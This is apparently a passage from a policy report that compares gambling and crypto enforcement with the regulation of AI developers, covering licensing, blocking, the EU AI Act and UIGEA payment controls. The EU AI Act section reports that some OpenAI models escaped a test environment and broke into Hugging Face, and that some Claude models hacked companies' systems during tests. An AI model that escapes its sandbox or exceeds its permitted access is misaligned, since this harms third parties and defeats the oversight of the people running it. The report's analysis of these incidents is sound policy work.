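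Gambling companies often argue that strict rules drive customers to illegal sites, and the survey gives this some support. Of 82 people who did not use unlicensed sites but might in future, 26 percent said that having to provide more information, such as bank statements, could lead them to do so. However, the interviewees did not seem to think about such rules when they chose where to gamble. In more recent research, the Commission lists wariness of data checks among the main reasons people use illegal sites, according to *Gambling Commission* (2026), an article on gambling.com.

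The same article gives another, more troubling reason. Britain has a free scheme called GAMSTOP, which lets people with a gambling problem bar themselves from every licensed site. Some of them then search for sites outside the scheme. One man told the researchers he would look for "someone who would take my money right now". Unlicensed companies advertise to this group by putting "not on GAMSTOP" in email subject lines, and one woman still got their calls after repeatedly changing her phone number. In the survey, 51 percent of respondents whose answers indicated problem gambling had used a site they knew or suspected was unlicensed, compared with 9 percent of all respondents.

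Bank records don't rely on people to remember or identify correctly which sites they have used. In October 2026 the Commission published a study of the accounts of people who had agreed to share their data, and it found 3,426 payments to illegal operators (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*). Among people who had made such payments repeatedly, 91 percent also used licensed operators, and 45 percent had scores that indicated problem gambling (*UKGC Study*, 2026). People who volunteer their bank data may not be typical, but the result agrees with the interviews, in which even enthusiasts for unlicensed sites did most of their gambling on licensed ones. Most of these customers used offshore sites in addition to the legal market rather than as a replacement for it.

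The number of people involved is still uncertain. The Commission's first regular survey figure, published in November 2026, was 1 percent (Halvorsen 2026, *UKGC*). Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*, notes the objection that this is a share of people, not of revenue, which matters if those few people gamble heavily. In a survey for the credit reference agency TransUnion, 12 percent of people aged 25 to 34 said that an unregulated betting site had defrauded them, according to Focus Gaming News' *Surveys raise concerns over illegal World Cup betting in UK*. Both figures seem unlikely to be right unless they describe very different groups. Respondents to the Commission's survey mistook licensed sites for unlicensed ones, and some of TransUnion's may have done the same.

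In a survey of 783 British respondents by BetBlocker, which provides software for blocking gambling sites, 39.3 percent had not checked whether a site had a licence, and only 9.2 percent had used the Commission's public register (*BetBlocker Survey Finds Many Users Skip Licence Checks On Gambling Sites*, 2026). *Four in ten unlicensed gambling users skip licence checks, BetBlocker survey finds* (Evans, 2026) describes those who did not check as users of unlicensed sites, so the 39.3 percent figure may not apply to gamblers in general. Either way, a public list of licensed providers seems to protect few people by itself.

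AI users would probably check even less. Many reach a model through another company's app and may not know who developed it or where the developer is based. Some of those who did look for an unlicensed model would do so because a licensed one had refused them, just as people on GAMSTOP look for sites that will still take their bets. A figure of 1 percent might reassure a gambling regulator, but it would be much less reassuring to an AI regulator if that 1 percent included the people who wanted help with a cyberattack.

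### Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023

Italy was an early test of how people react when a government takes an AI service away. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered a stop to ChatGPT, then four months old, because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's collection of personal data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns.

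David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied how the ban affected programmers on GitHub, a website that stores and shares code and records what each user does. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of their study, used data on over 8,000 people to compare the change in Italy with the change over the same days in Austria and France, which had no ban. Programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 percent less likely to publish a finished version of their software on the first two working days of the ban, but were back to normal by the third. The study found no effect on programmers without an affiliation or on broader measures of activity.

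The paper that replaced it did not repeat that figure. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the ban began. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italians did close fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced programmers did better, and were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners in 2023 lost time to wrong answers they could not recognise, but admit that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

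A later study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Output by the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

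The short period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied cannot fully explain why they found no overall effect, although Bonabi and colleagues give it as the reason. Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of about 8 percent in the first week alone, and that week contains the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The two teams also used different comparison countries and defined inexperience differently. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did in a week, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything on a given day. It seems safest to conclude that the ban had a small effect on programmers, and that its effect on beginners is unknown.

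The evidence that people tried to get around the ban is more consistent. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries chosen to resemble it before the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on a scale where 100 is the highest level recorded. The increase faded over the next three days, as one would expect if people soon found what they needed. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by roughly a tenth over the week, but only for connections that are harder for websites to detect. The later paper also reports a sudden jump in such activity.

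Searches do not show how many people succeeded, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Still, the timing is a problem for Bonabi and colleagues. They tested whether VPNs had affected their results by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people would have started using one by then. If many Italians kept their access, those who did lose ChatGPT lost more than the average of 6.4 percent.

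The Italian case is a limited precedent for developers moving abroad. OpenAI enforced the block itself and wanted to come back, so users were evading a company that was cooperating with their government. A developer that had left to avoid a country's rules would have little reason to turn away people with VPNs. Programmers who now hand whole tasks to AI agents would probably also lose far more from a withdrawal than programmers did in 2023, and would have a stronger motive to get around it. Programmers then mostly asked ChatGPT questions and copied pieces of code from its answers, and many had used it for only a few weeks.

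### Later withdrawals of AI services

Since 2023, companies have taken AI services away from users for many other reasons. The effects are best documented for AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) sorts these events by what the user loses. The companion service Soulmate shut down, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model to which some ChatGPT users had become attached. Character.AI barred users under 18 from its chats. In other cases the companion remained available, and users lost only one way of reaching it.

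SpicyChat is the closest case to a government putting pressure on an intermediary. Its iPhone app disappeared from Apple's App Store and later stopped working for people who had already installed it. Users complained about the inconvenience, but they could keep talking to the same companion through the website. The study concludes that losing one means of access need not interrupt the relationship if another is available.

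People attached to a particular AI companion may not accept a substitute, so they have more reason than most users to follow a provider that moves. A programmer who loses one model can usually switch to another, though switching takes some time. If a companion provider moved abroad and kept its website open, its attached users would probably be among the last to leave, and a regulator concerned about emotional dependence would have lost its power over the company serving them.

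## Tying the rules to where customers are

A company's move abroad matters less if the rules never depended on where it is based. Under activity-based licensing, anyone who serves a country's residents needs that country's licence, wherever the company is. Britain adopted this approach for gambling through the Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014. Until then, a betting company in Gibraltar could serve British customers under its Gibraltar licence. The Act required it to hold a British one.

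FATF's standards for crypto require countries to license or register firms created on their territory, and allow countries to require the same of foreign firms that serve their residents. In its 2025 survey, FATF counted 80 jurisdictions with licensing or registration rules, of which 37, or 46 percent, also applied them to foreign firms based on their activity in the market. In the other 43, a firm could sell to residents from abroad without a local licence. The figure of 37 counts jurisdictions with such laws, whether or not they enforce them. Most jurisdictions told FATF that they had trouble finding foreign firms and enforcing rules against those with no local presence.

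### Deciding who is serving residents

People can open a website from almost anywhere, so a country that wants to license foreign providers has to define what it means to serve its residents, or providers can dispute whether its rules cover them. In 2025, New Zealand's supervisor contacted 20 foreign crypto firms that appeared to have customers there, and 12 argued that the country's rules did not apply to them because they had no premises in New Zealand.

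Argentina leaves less to argue about. A foreign crypto firm has to register if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It uses a web address ending in ".ar".
- It has commercial arrangements, including through affiliates or other companies, that let it receive money from Argentine residents.
- It clearly directs its services at Argentine residents, for example by advertising to them.
- It gets more than 20 percent of its worldwide turnover from activities involving Argentine residents.

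The turnover condition covers a firm that avoids local advertising and local payment channels but still depends on the country for much of its business. Because the threshold is a percentage, small firms reach it with less local business. A firm with a turnover of $100 million reaches it at $20 million of Argentine business, while one with $10 billion could take $1.9 billion from Argentines and stay below it. A similar rule for AI would miss most frontier developers outside their largest markets. A threshold set at a fixed number of local users, or a fixed amount of local revenue, would cover them better.

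Argentina makes an exception for customers who approach a foreign firm unprompted, which lawyers call reverse solicitation. The EU's crypto regulation has a similar exception for a client who acts "at its own exclusive initiative", provided the firm has not solicited business in the EU first. This is reasonable, because a country has a stronger claim to regulate a company that seeks out its residents than one that merely accepts their orders. But a provider that wants to avoid a licence will say that all its customers found it unprompted, and a regulator will struggle to prove otherwise when the customers came through a friend or a search engine.

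This exception could do much more damage in an AI law. People already know the leading chatbots and go to them without seeing an advertisement. A developer could stop advertising in a country, take down the local-language page, and still serve most of its users there without a licence.

Britain's rules on promoting crypto are harder to avoid because they apply to any promotion from abroad that is "capable of having an effect" in the country, even if the company was not aiming at British customers. *Global cryptoexchange sued by UK regulator for breaching financial promotions rules*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that a company cannot escape the rules by announcing that its offers are not for British users. It generally needs working systems that stop them from taking part. A similar rule for AI would require developers, who know far more about their users than the regulator does,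 to keep unlicensed services away from residents.

### A local office with real authority

A licence gives the regulator someone to deal with, but that person may have no power. FATF describes "dummy" compliance officers, whom some foreign crypto firms appoint to satisfy a local rule. These officers cannot see customer records, are too junior to decide anything and have no access to senior managers. India therefore requires each firm's principal officer to live in the country, work full time for that firm alone and have unrestricted access to its internal systems. Its financial intelligence unit interviews the officer before registering the firm. Singapore requires a resident executive director, a compliance officer based there and an office that the public can visit.

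Even a real office is of little use if the customers officially belong to some other part of the group. French investigators have asked crypto firms in France about particular customers and been told that a different branch served them, in several cases from a country with weak crypto rules or none. In Spain, one such "branch" turned out to be an independent data-processing company that had no crypto licence and disputed a foreign authority's right to question it.

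Japan dealt with this problem by making Binance move its Japanese customers to a locally registered company. Binance had reportedly left Japan in 2018 after an earlier warning from regulators, but it was still serving Japanese residents from its global platform without registration. The Financial Services Agency sent it a letter warning it to stop. Binance then bought a crypto firm already registered in Japan, renamed it Binance Japan, and agreed to serve Japanese residents only through that company.

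Binance had to transfer its Japanese customers' accounts and personal data from its global platform to a local one, and every customer had to pass a new identity check before using the local platform. By 30 November 2023 Binance had stopped letting Japanese residents trade on the global platform. Customers who had not switched to the local platform could only withdraw their assets from the global one.

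This is an actual result, since a named company changed what it did by a known date. FATF's account, which comes from the Japanese regulator, does not give the number of customers who moved or the number who took their money to another unregistered exchange. Binance also had other reasons to cooperate. In the same month it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion, so it probably wanted to avoid a fight with another large regulator. Other foreign exchanges ignored repeated Japanese warnings, and in early 2025 the Japanese regulator asked Apple and Google to remove those exchanges' apps from their Japanese stores.

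An AI regulator could copy the requirement for a local officer almost unchanged. The officer would need access to the developer's test results, incident reports and security records, and enough seniority to have a service suspended. Moving customers to a local subsidiary would achieve less than it did in Japan. Once Japanese customers' accounts were with Binance Japan, the regulator could reach most of what it cared about. An AI developer's local subsidiary might hold its customers' conversations and run a copy of the model in a local data centre, but the parent company would still train the next model abroad.

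### Britain's rules on crypto promotions

Britain made it harder for foreign exchanges to reach British consumers by restricting their advertising. From 8 October 2023, nobody could promote crypto to those consumers without being authorised or registered, having an authorised firm approve the promotion, or qualifying for an exemption. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A licensing regime for crypto services follows in October 2027 and will probably cover foreign firms that trade with British consumers.

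Before the promotion rules took effect, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces them, surveyed unregistered foreign firms with British customers. Only 24 replied; FATF and the law firm Linklaters put the number surveyed at 150 or more. The FCA then began publishing alerts about firms that broke the rules, and asked app stores, search engines, social media companies and domain registrars to remove or block those firms' promotions.

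Much of the information published since then measures the FCA's effort. The best evidence of what it achieved in the first year is a Financial Times finding reported in BeInCrypto's *FCA’s Push to Regulate Illegal Crypto Ads in UK Hits Roadblock*. For apps, an FCA official said how many were actually removed in an interview published by cryptonewz (2024).

| Figure | Period | Effort or result |
|---|---|---|
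| More than 2,300 alerts about illegal promotions (FATF) | To early 2026 | Effort |
| 54 percent of 1,702 alerts led to the removal of the advertisements (BeInCrypto) | October 2023 to October 2024 | Result |
| More than 60 requests to Apple and Google to remove apps (FATF) | To early 2026 | Effort |
| 48 apps removed (cryptonewz) | To August 2024 | Result |
| More than 1,000 scam websites taken down (FATF) | To early 2026 | Result, though a scammer can open another site |

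At that removal rate, nearly 800 alerts in the first year had not got the advertisements taken down. PYMNTS's *UK Finance Watchdog Pulls 35 Crypto Apps Off Market* reports that 35 apps had been removed by the end of 2023, less than three months after the rules began, so the next seven months added only 13. Removals may have slowed because the FCA dealt with the most obvious cases first. Even these results measure only what British consumers could see, not how many went on using unregistered exchanges, which is what the rules were meant to reduce.

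The case of HTX shows more clearly what happens when a provider refuses to cooperate. HTX, formerly Huobi, was one of the exchanges that China closed to yuan trading in 2017. According to the FCA, it was the sixth most visited crypto provider in Britain in 2023. The FCA wrote to it three times before the rules began and put it on a public warning list on the day they took effect. When the FCA wrote again in October 2024, HTX replied only that it had "stopped targeting any UK consumers". It did not answer a final letter in August 2025.

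An FCA employee nevertheless managed to trade on HTX from a British internet address, after proving their identity with a British driving licence. In October 2025, two years after the rules began, the FCA sued, the first time it had taken a crypto firm to court over illegal marketing. It named a Panamanian company, Huobi Global S.A., and several groups of "persons unknown" as defendants, because HTX concealed who owned and ran it. HTX restricted new British registrations only after the FCA sued. According to the FCA, existing customers could still log in and see the illegal promotions, and HTX had given no assurance that the change would last.

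British visits to HTX fell from about 4.6 million in 2023 to 13,000 in 2024, a drop of more than 99 percent, before anyone sued. If the figures are comparable, the warnings and the loss of advertising may have worked far better than HTX's behaviour suggests. But users may also have hidden their location with VPNs, and an exchange that changes its name may change its web address too. The drop is large enough to matter, but its cause is too unclear for it to be reliable evidence that the measures worked.

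Solicitors Journal's *FCA v HTX* argues that a ruling would probably have little effect on operators who remain unidentified or don't submit to the English courts, and that the case is mainly a deterrent. But the FCA says most firms responded well to the new rules. A licence requirement works best on known companies that want to do business in the country, as Binance did in Japan. Most frontier developers are closer to Binance than to HTX because they depend on investors and large business customers.

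### How blocking works, and how users get round it

When a provider refuses to get a licence, the country where its customers live can try to make its service harder to reach. India does this on a fairly large scale. It blocked a Caribbean platform that presented itself as a gambling site while changing crypto into ordinary money for Indian residents. Investigators found the platform after an Indian exchange reported suspicious transfers. Indian authorities have also taken down 85 web addresses belonging to unregistered crypto firms, using an online portal that sends removal notices to internet companies.

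Governments usually block a website through internet providers' name servers, which look up the numerical address behind a web address. They order the providers to stop returning the correct numerical address for that site. A user can get round this in minutes by choosing a different name server in the device's settings. Providers can also refuse to carry traffic to the numerical address, which is harder to evade but can cut off unrelated sites that share it. A VPN defeats both methods, because the provider sees only a connection to the VPN company. The blocked company can also open a copy of its site at a new address.

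App stores are easier for a government to deal with, because Apple and Google control most of the market and can remove an app in one country. But people who already have the app can often keep using it, though they may stop getting updates. Others can change the country on their store account, install the app from a website if they have an Android phone, or open the service in a browser, as SpicyChat's users did.

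A provider that wants to obey can block customers by location much better than a government can, because it can ask for identity documents, phone numbers and payment cards as well as check where a connection comes from. But if it is only pretending to obey, it can help customers evade these checks. The exchange OKX had an official policy of blocking Americans, but its staff advised American customers on how to get past the block with false information. OKX pleaded guilty in the United States in February 2025.

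Blocking an AI service would probably stop casual users and most large businesses, since a bank or hospital is unlikely to use a VPN to evade the law. Many individuals would get around the block, as the surge in Italian searches for VPNs in 2023 suggests. Blocking the developer's own website would also not stop people who use its model through another company's app, because the app can send their requests to the model from a server abroad. To reach that use, a regulator would have to put a duty on the company that offers the app. Blocking also can't stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded, because they can run it without connecting to the developer.

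Developers can more easily apply a rule based on a user's location than one based on nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that after the American order of June 2026 against foreign users, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. A developer can immediately estimate a user's location from the internet connection, though imperfectly.

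### The EU AI Act

China has the closest thing to a licence for AI services. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every service open to the public there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Developers must document these models, and for the most powerful ones they must also assess risks, test for misuse and report serious incidents.

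*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the Act covers foreign providers if they offer AI systems on the European market or if organisations in the EU use what those systems produce. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Since that date the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a large developer this is probably the more serious threat. A company with a turnover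 of $50 billion would risk a fine of at most $1.5 billion, which it might be willing to pay to avoid a rule it hated, but if it were shut out of the market it would lose its European revenue every year.

On paper, the AI Office can do all three things that effective oversight requires, at least for models on the European market. So far it has mostly tried to find out what developers are doing. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety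 incidents.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November a group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament was urging EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Their open letter also complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for staff who could check claims about compute and test results. By the standard applied to the FCA's alerts, the questions count as effort, and the quality of the answers will show whether they achieved anything.

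Staffing may limit how far the Commission can go. Just before its powers began, it introduced an enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). That is about one person for each company that received a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

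The Act also requires less local presence than the crypto rules do. It calls for foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, but this can be an outside firm that serves several clients. Mätzler is a partner in one such firm. The representative can pass on letters and keep documents in order, but probably can't inspect a developer's systems or suspend a model. India's and Singapore's rules try to ensure that kind of access and control for crypto.

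### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Critics of strict rules often warn that companies will keep their best products away. Apple did this in June 2026, when it announced that Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and a dispute over how Siri AI should coexist with rival assistants. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers and its headset. The AI Act is therefore unlikely to have been the obstacle, since it applies to Siri on a Mac too.

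The Commission published answers to questions about the delay that differ rather a lot from Apple's account, according to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026). Siri AI was still missing from European phones in October, and Apple had decided not to sell its HomeView device in the EU either, according to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026).

Meta brought its personal agent, Muse, to the EU only after launching it in the United States and Canada (Vegvari 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*). In both cases the company kept selling other products in the EU, so the Commission kept its power over the company. A developer with only one important product would give up much more by withholding it, and the regulator would lose much more of its power over that developer.

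### Developers that don't need the market

All of these tools depend on a company wanting customers in the country. Binance gave in to Japan because it wanted to keep its Japanese customers. A frontier developer can do at least three dangerous things without European customers: train a powerful model, use it inside the company, and sell it elsewhere. The AI Act covers a foreign provider if it offers AI in the EU or if people there use what its systems produce, so a developer that meets neither condition falls outside the Act.

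The incidents that prompted the Commission's questions show that this problem is real, because in each case the danger came from a developer's own testing. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Days later Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Euronext reported. According to the open letter to EU leaders, such incidents affected European computer systems.

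The Commission could question both companies because they sell in Europe. Its officials said both companies had told it about the incidents before the news became public, although a member of the European Parliament who had helped write the Act complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's from a company blog post. A developer with no European business would have had much less reason to notify the Commission.

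A customer country can narrow the gap by setting conditions that cover the whole company. It could license only developers that report on their unreleased models, protect the weights and let inspectors see internal tests, wherever they are run. The EU has already gone somewhat beyond the products on sale by asking the developers how they changed their security and safety practices after the incidents. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was also pressing for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access if needed once those powers began.

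A developer will accept such conditions only while the market is worth more to it than what it has to give up. At present this gives large markets more leverage. A developer that left the EU would have less to spend on its next model, and investors would notice. Argentina would have much less leverage. Every market could lose leverage if developers start to gain more from using their best models to speed up their own research than from selling access to them. Such a company might give up a large market to keep its work private, and would then no longer need to answer to that market's regulator.

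A developer could also try to keep its European revenue while avoiding the licence conditions. It might train its new model in a company abroad and sell to European customers through another company, which would have an older model and no information about the new one. Regulators in France and Spain have already encountered this arrangement in crypto. To prevent it, the law would have to treat the whole group as the provider, including any company that supplies the model, and refuse the licence if any part of the group would not answer the regulator's questions.

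## Cutting off payments and finance

A provider that refuses to get a licence still needs its customers' money. Most customers pay by card or from a bank account in their own country, so their government may be able to stop the payment even when it cannot act against the provider directly. The United States tried this against offshore betting with UIGEA, the 2006 law on payments for unlawful online bets.

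UIGEA's ban on accepting payments, in the U.S. Code, applies to the gambling business, not to the gambler who pays. The law also enlists banks, card issuers and other payment companies to help block these payments (Congressional Research Service, *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act and Its Implementing Regulations*, 2009). The Federal Reserve and the Treasury had to write rules for these companies, and published them in November 2008, two years after the law passed.

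### One deposit, from card to poker site

Suppose an American deposits $100 at an offshore poker site with a credit card:

1. The site sends the card details to its own bank, often through a payment processor, a middleman that handles payments for many merchants.
2. This bank, called the acquiring bank, labels the charge with a four-digit code for the merchant's type of business. The code for gambling is 7995.
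3. The card network, such as Visa or MasterCard, passes the request to the issuing bank, which gave the gambler the card.
4. The issuing bank reads the code and approves or declines the charge.
5. If it approves, the money travels through the network to the acquiring bank and on to the site, which adds $100 to the gambler's balance.

A betting site commits its crime when it accepts a customer's money, and the banking rules are meant to stop the payment before then. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008) requires the payment processor, the card network, the customer's bank (the issuing bank) and the site's bank (the acquiring bank) to have procedures for blocking such payments, but only at their American offices. If the acquiring bank is abroad, the issuing bank is left to do most of the blocking, though it has never dealt with the site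 and relies on a code that the foreign bank supplied.

Other kinds of payment go through fewer checks.

| Kind of payment | Who must have blocking procedures | How an offshore site could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The network, both banks and any processor | Get a false code for the charge |
| Electronic cheque, which takes money directly from a bank account | The American bank that requests the money for the merchant, and any processor | Open the account in another business's name |
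| Wire transfer | Only the bank that receives the money | Receive the money at a bank abroad |
| Paper cheque | Only the bank where the site deposits it | Deposit it at a bank abroad |

The regulators knew about the gap for wire transfers. They considered making banks ask customers whether they were sending money to illegal gambling sites, but few customers would have answered truthfully, according to Gambling and the Law's *The Final UIGEA Regs Should Help Land Based Casinos*.

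### Why payment companies are chokepoints

A chokepoint is an intermediary or input that a provider needs and that few companies supply. Thousands of banks issue cards, but almost all depend on a few networks. When Visa and MasterCard began requiring a special code for online gambling in about 2001, every issuing bank could easily refuse those charges. Foreign acquiring banks' contracts with the networks required them to use the code too.

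Payment processors are a chokepoint for smaller merchants, which often can't accept card payments any other way. If a bank or card network drops a processor, all the merchants that rely on it may lose the ability to accept cards at once.

Correspondent banks matter for larger transfers. A small bank in Costa Rica cannot move dollars into or out of American accounts, so it keeps an account with a bigger bank that can, called its correspondent. American regulators can pressure the correspondent even if they have no power over the Costa Rican bank. UIGEA's rules made little use of this. They exempt the banks in the middle of a wire transfer, and if the government tells an American bank that a foreign bank has sent it gambling payments, the American bank may only need to send the foreign bank a warning letter.

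Blocking payments by code also stops lawful ones. Gambling and the Law's *The New UIGEA Regulations* reports that North Dakota and New Hampshire sold lottery subscriptions online quite successfully until Visa changed its code for lottery tickets from government services to gambling. The banking rules don't require anyone to refuse lawful bets, but they protect a bank from being sued over a refused payment if it reasonably believed the payment was unlawful. This gives a cautious bank good reason to refuse more payments than the rules require.

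Most American banks were already declining charges with the gambling code before UIGEA, according to the Justice Department's September 2011 civil complaint against the poker companies (*Verified First Amended Complaint*). PartyGaming and the other listed companies left the American market two years before the banking rules existed. UIGEA therefore probably achieved more at first by making it a crime to accept payments than by making banks block them.

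### How poker companies disguised their payments

PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker stayed, and had to get their players' money past banks that didn't want to handle it. They began by putting false codes on card transactions. People working for Full Tilt and Absolute Poker also set up fake online flower shops and pet supply stores, which opened merchant accounts with banks abroad. The American issuing bank would see a poker deposit as a purchase from one of these shops. The card networks often discovered the fake shops, so the companies kept others in reserve. An Absolute Poker document from 2007 listed about twenty fake shops.

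The companies also used prepaid cards, which gamblers could load from a credit card without the transaction carrying a gambling code. They arranged fake customer reviews to make the cards seem to have another purpose.

Because the networks kept catching them, the companies relied increasingly on electronic cheques. They needed accounts at American banks for these, which processors opened under false pretences. An Australian processor, Intabill, handled at least $543 million this way between mid-2007 and March 2009. In another scheme, processors told Citibank, Wells Fargo and other banks that the money was for environmentally friendly household goods. The banks found out within months and closed the accounts, and the government seized the money.

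The disguise confused customers too. By May 2009, PokerStars payments often appeared on bank statements under 30 or more different names. Players who didn't recognise a charge told their bank they had never shopped there, and the bank reversed the payment. PokerStars worried that these reversals would damage its processors' relations with their banks.

In late 2009 PokerStars and Full Tilt started looking for banks that would knowingly handle poker payments. Their payment processors approached small local banks in financial trouble, including SunFirst Bank in Utah. According to prosecutors, SunFirst's vice chairman agreed to handle the payments in return for a $10 million investment in the bank, and later asked for a $20,000 "bonus". SunFirst handled more than $200 million.

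These details are the prosecutors' allegations, but the basic method is not in doubt. Ryan Lang, who found processors for all three companies, pleaded guilty in February 2012, after three other defendants had done the same (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Payment Processor for Internet Poker Companies Pleads Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court*, 2012).

### How the disguise led to bank-fraud charges

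Lying to American banks exposed the companies to much more serious charges than illegal gambling. Conspiracy to commit bank and wire fraud carried up to 30 years in prison, compared with up to five for accepting payments in breach of UIGEA. Prosecutors brought the conspiracy charge against nine of the eleven defendants in April 2011, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The government also sought at least $3 billion from the companies and the defendants.

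The fraud charge had another advantage because it depended on what the defendants had told banks. It was more debatable whether online poker was illegal gambling, and eight months later the Justice Department itself decided that federal law did not forbid all online gambling.

The seizures also gave the government something to bargain with. Full Tilt signed its agreement with the prosecutors within five days and in return regained the use of its seized domain name.

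For four and a half years, UIGEA failed to stop payments, and the three companies took in billions of dollars from Americans. But it made their business more expensive and less reliable. Processors charged them much higher fees than they charged ordinary merchants, and Intabill ended up owing them tens of millions of dollars. Full Tilt's uncollected deposits date from about summer 2010, when it began to have serious trouble processing American payments.

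An AI regulator that needed to act quickly could not rely on the same sequence, because a developer could train several generations of models in four and a half years.

### What casino share prices can show

In *Internet Gaming Regulation*, the best-known statistical study of UIGEA's effects, Johnson, Singh and Zhou (2015) examined the share prices of American casino companies and their suppliers, which competed with the offshore sites. They did not measure whether the law made Americans gamble less online.

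They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market, using 255 days of trading that ended 40 days before the event. They then calculated an "abnormal return" for each day around the event:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* is the company's usual daily return when the market is flat, and *b* is how strongly its shares follow the market. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives an estimate of how much the event changed the company's value.

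| Event | Companies | Average abnormal return | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes UIGEA, September 2006 | 25 | +2.86% | 4% |
| Final banking rules, 2008 | 21 | −0.98% | 33% |
| Charges against the poker companies, April 2011 | 18 | +1.77% | 14% |
| Justice Department says some online gambling is legal, December 2011 | 19 | +3.55% | 0.8% |

The rise in 2006 totaled more than $1.6 billion, and companies that earned a larger share of their revenue from casinos gained more. This fits an earlier estimate that every dollar Americans spent on online gambling cost casinos 27 to 30 cents. Investors seem to have expected some online gamblers to return to casinos.

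But a share price reflects what investors expect, and they had to judge UIGEA within days of the vote. They could not know that PokerStars would keep American players for another four and a half years. The study has no data on how many people gambled online or how much they spent, so the 2.86 percent is not evidence that anyone stopped. The sample is also small, and any other news that moved casino shares that week would have affected most of these companies together.

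The later events make the result harder to interpret. Shares did not rise significantly when prosecutors shut the three poker sites out of the American market. Johnson and colleagues suggest that investors were pleased to see competitors go but feared that American casinos would never be allowed online. The result for the banking rules may mean very little, because the study may have tested the wrong days. The article dates the rules to 11 December 2008 in one place and 12 November in another, and the regulators published them in November.

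### Crypto deposits and the Indian exchanges

A gambler can now avoid card codes by buying cryptocurrency and sending it to the site. The bank sees a payment to a crypto exchange, and no bank handles the transfer from the exchange to the site. UIGEA's rules cover cards, cheques, wire transfers, electronic bank payments and some money-transfer companies, but do not mention crypto. An exchange may count as a money-transfer company, but a transfer between two private wallets involves no company.

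Most crypto users still start with ordinary money and want to end with it, so authorities can try to cut off payments where users convert between the two. According to FATF, unregistered foreign exchanges that serve Indians take deposits by card or through the Unified Payments Interface, India's system for instant bank transfers. They pay customers out through exchanges registered in India or other law-abiding intermediaries. An exchange that claims to be outside India's reach therefore depends on Indian companies for both deposits and withdrawals.

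These companies can't always tell who they are dealing with. In Estonia, an unlicensed foreign trading firm got access to a licensed exchange by posing as several private individuals. Investigators noticed that the accounts traded far too often and too regularly to belong to ordinary people. India has set up a working group in which banks, payment companies and registered exchanges identify such warning signs. That seems more promising than relying on merchant codes, since a provider can change its name more easily than its pattern of payments.

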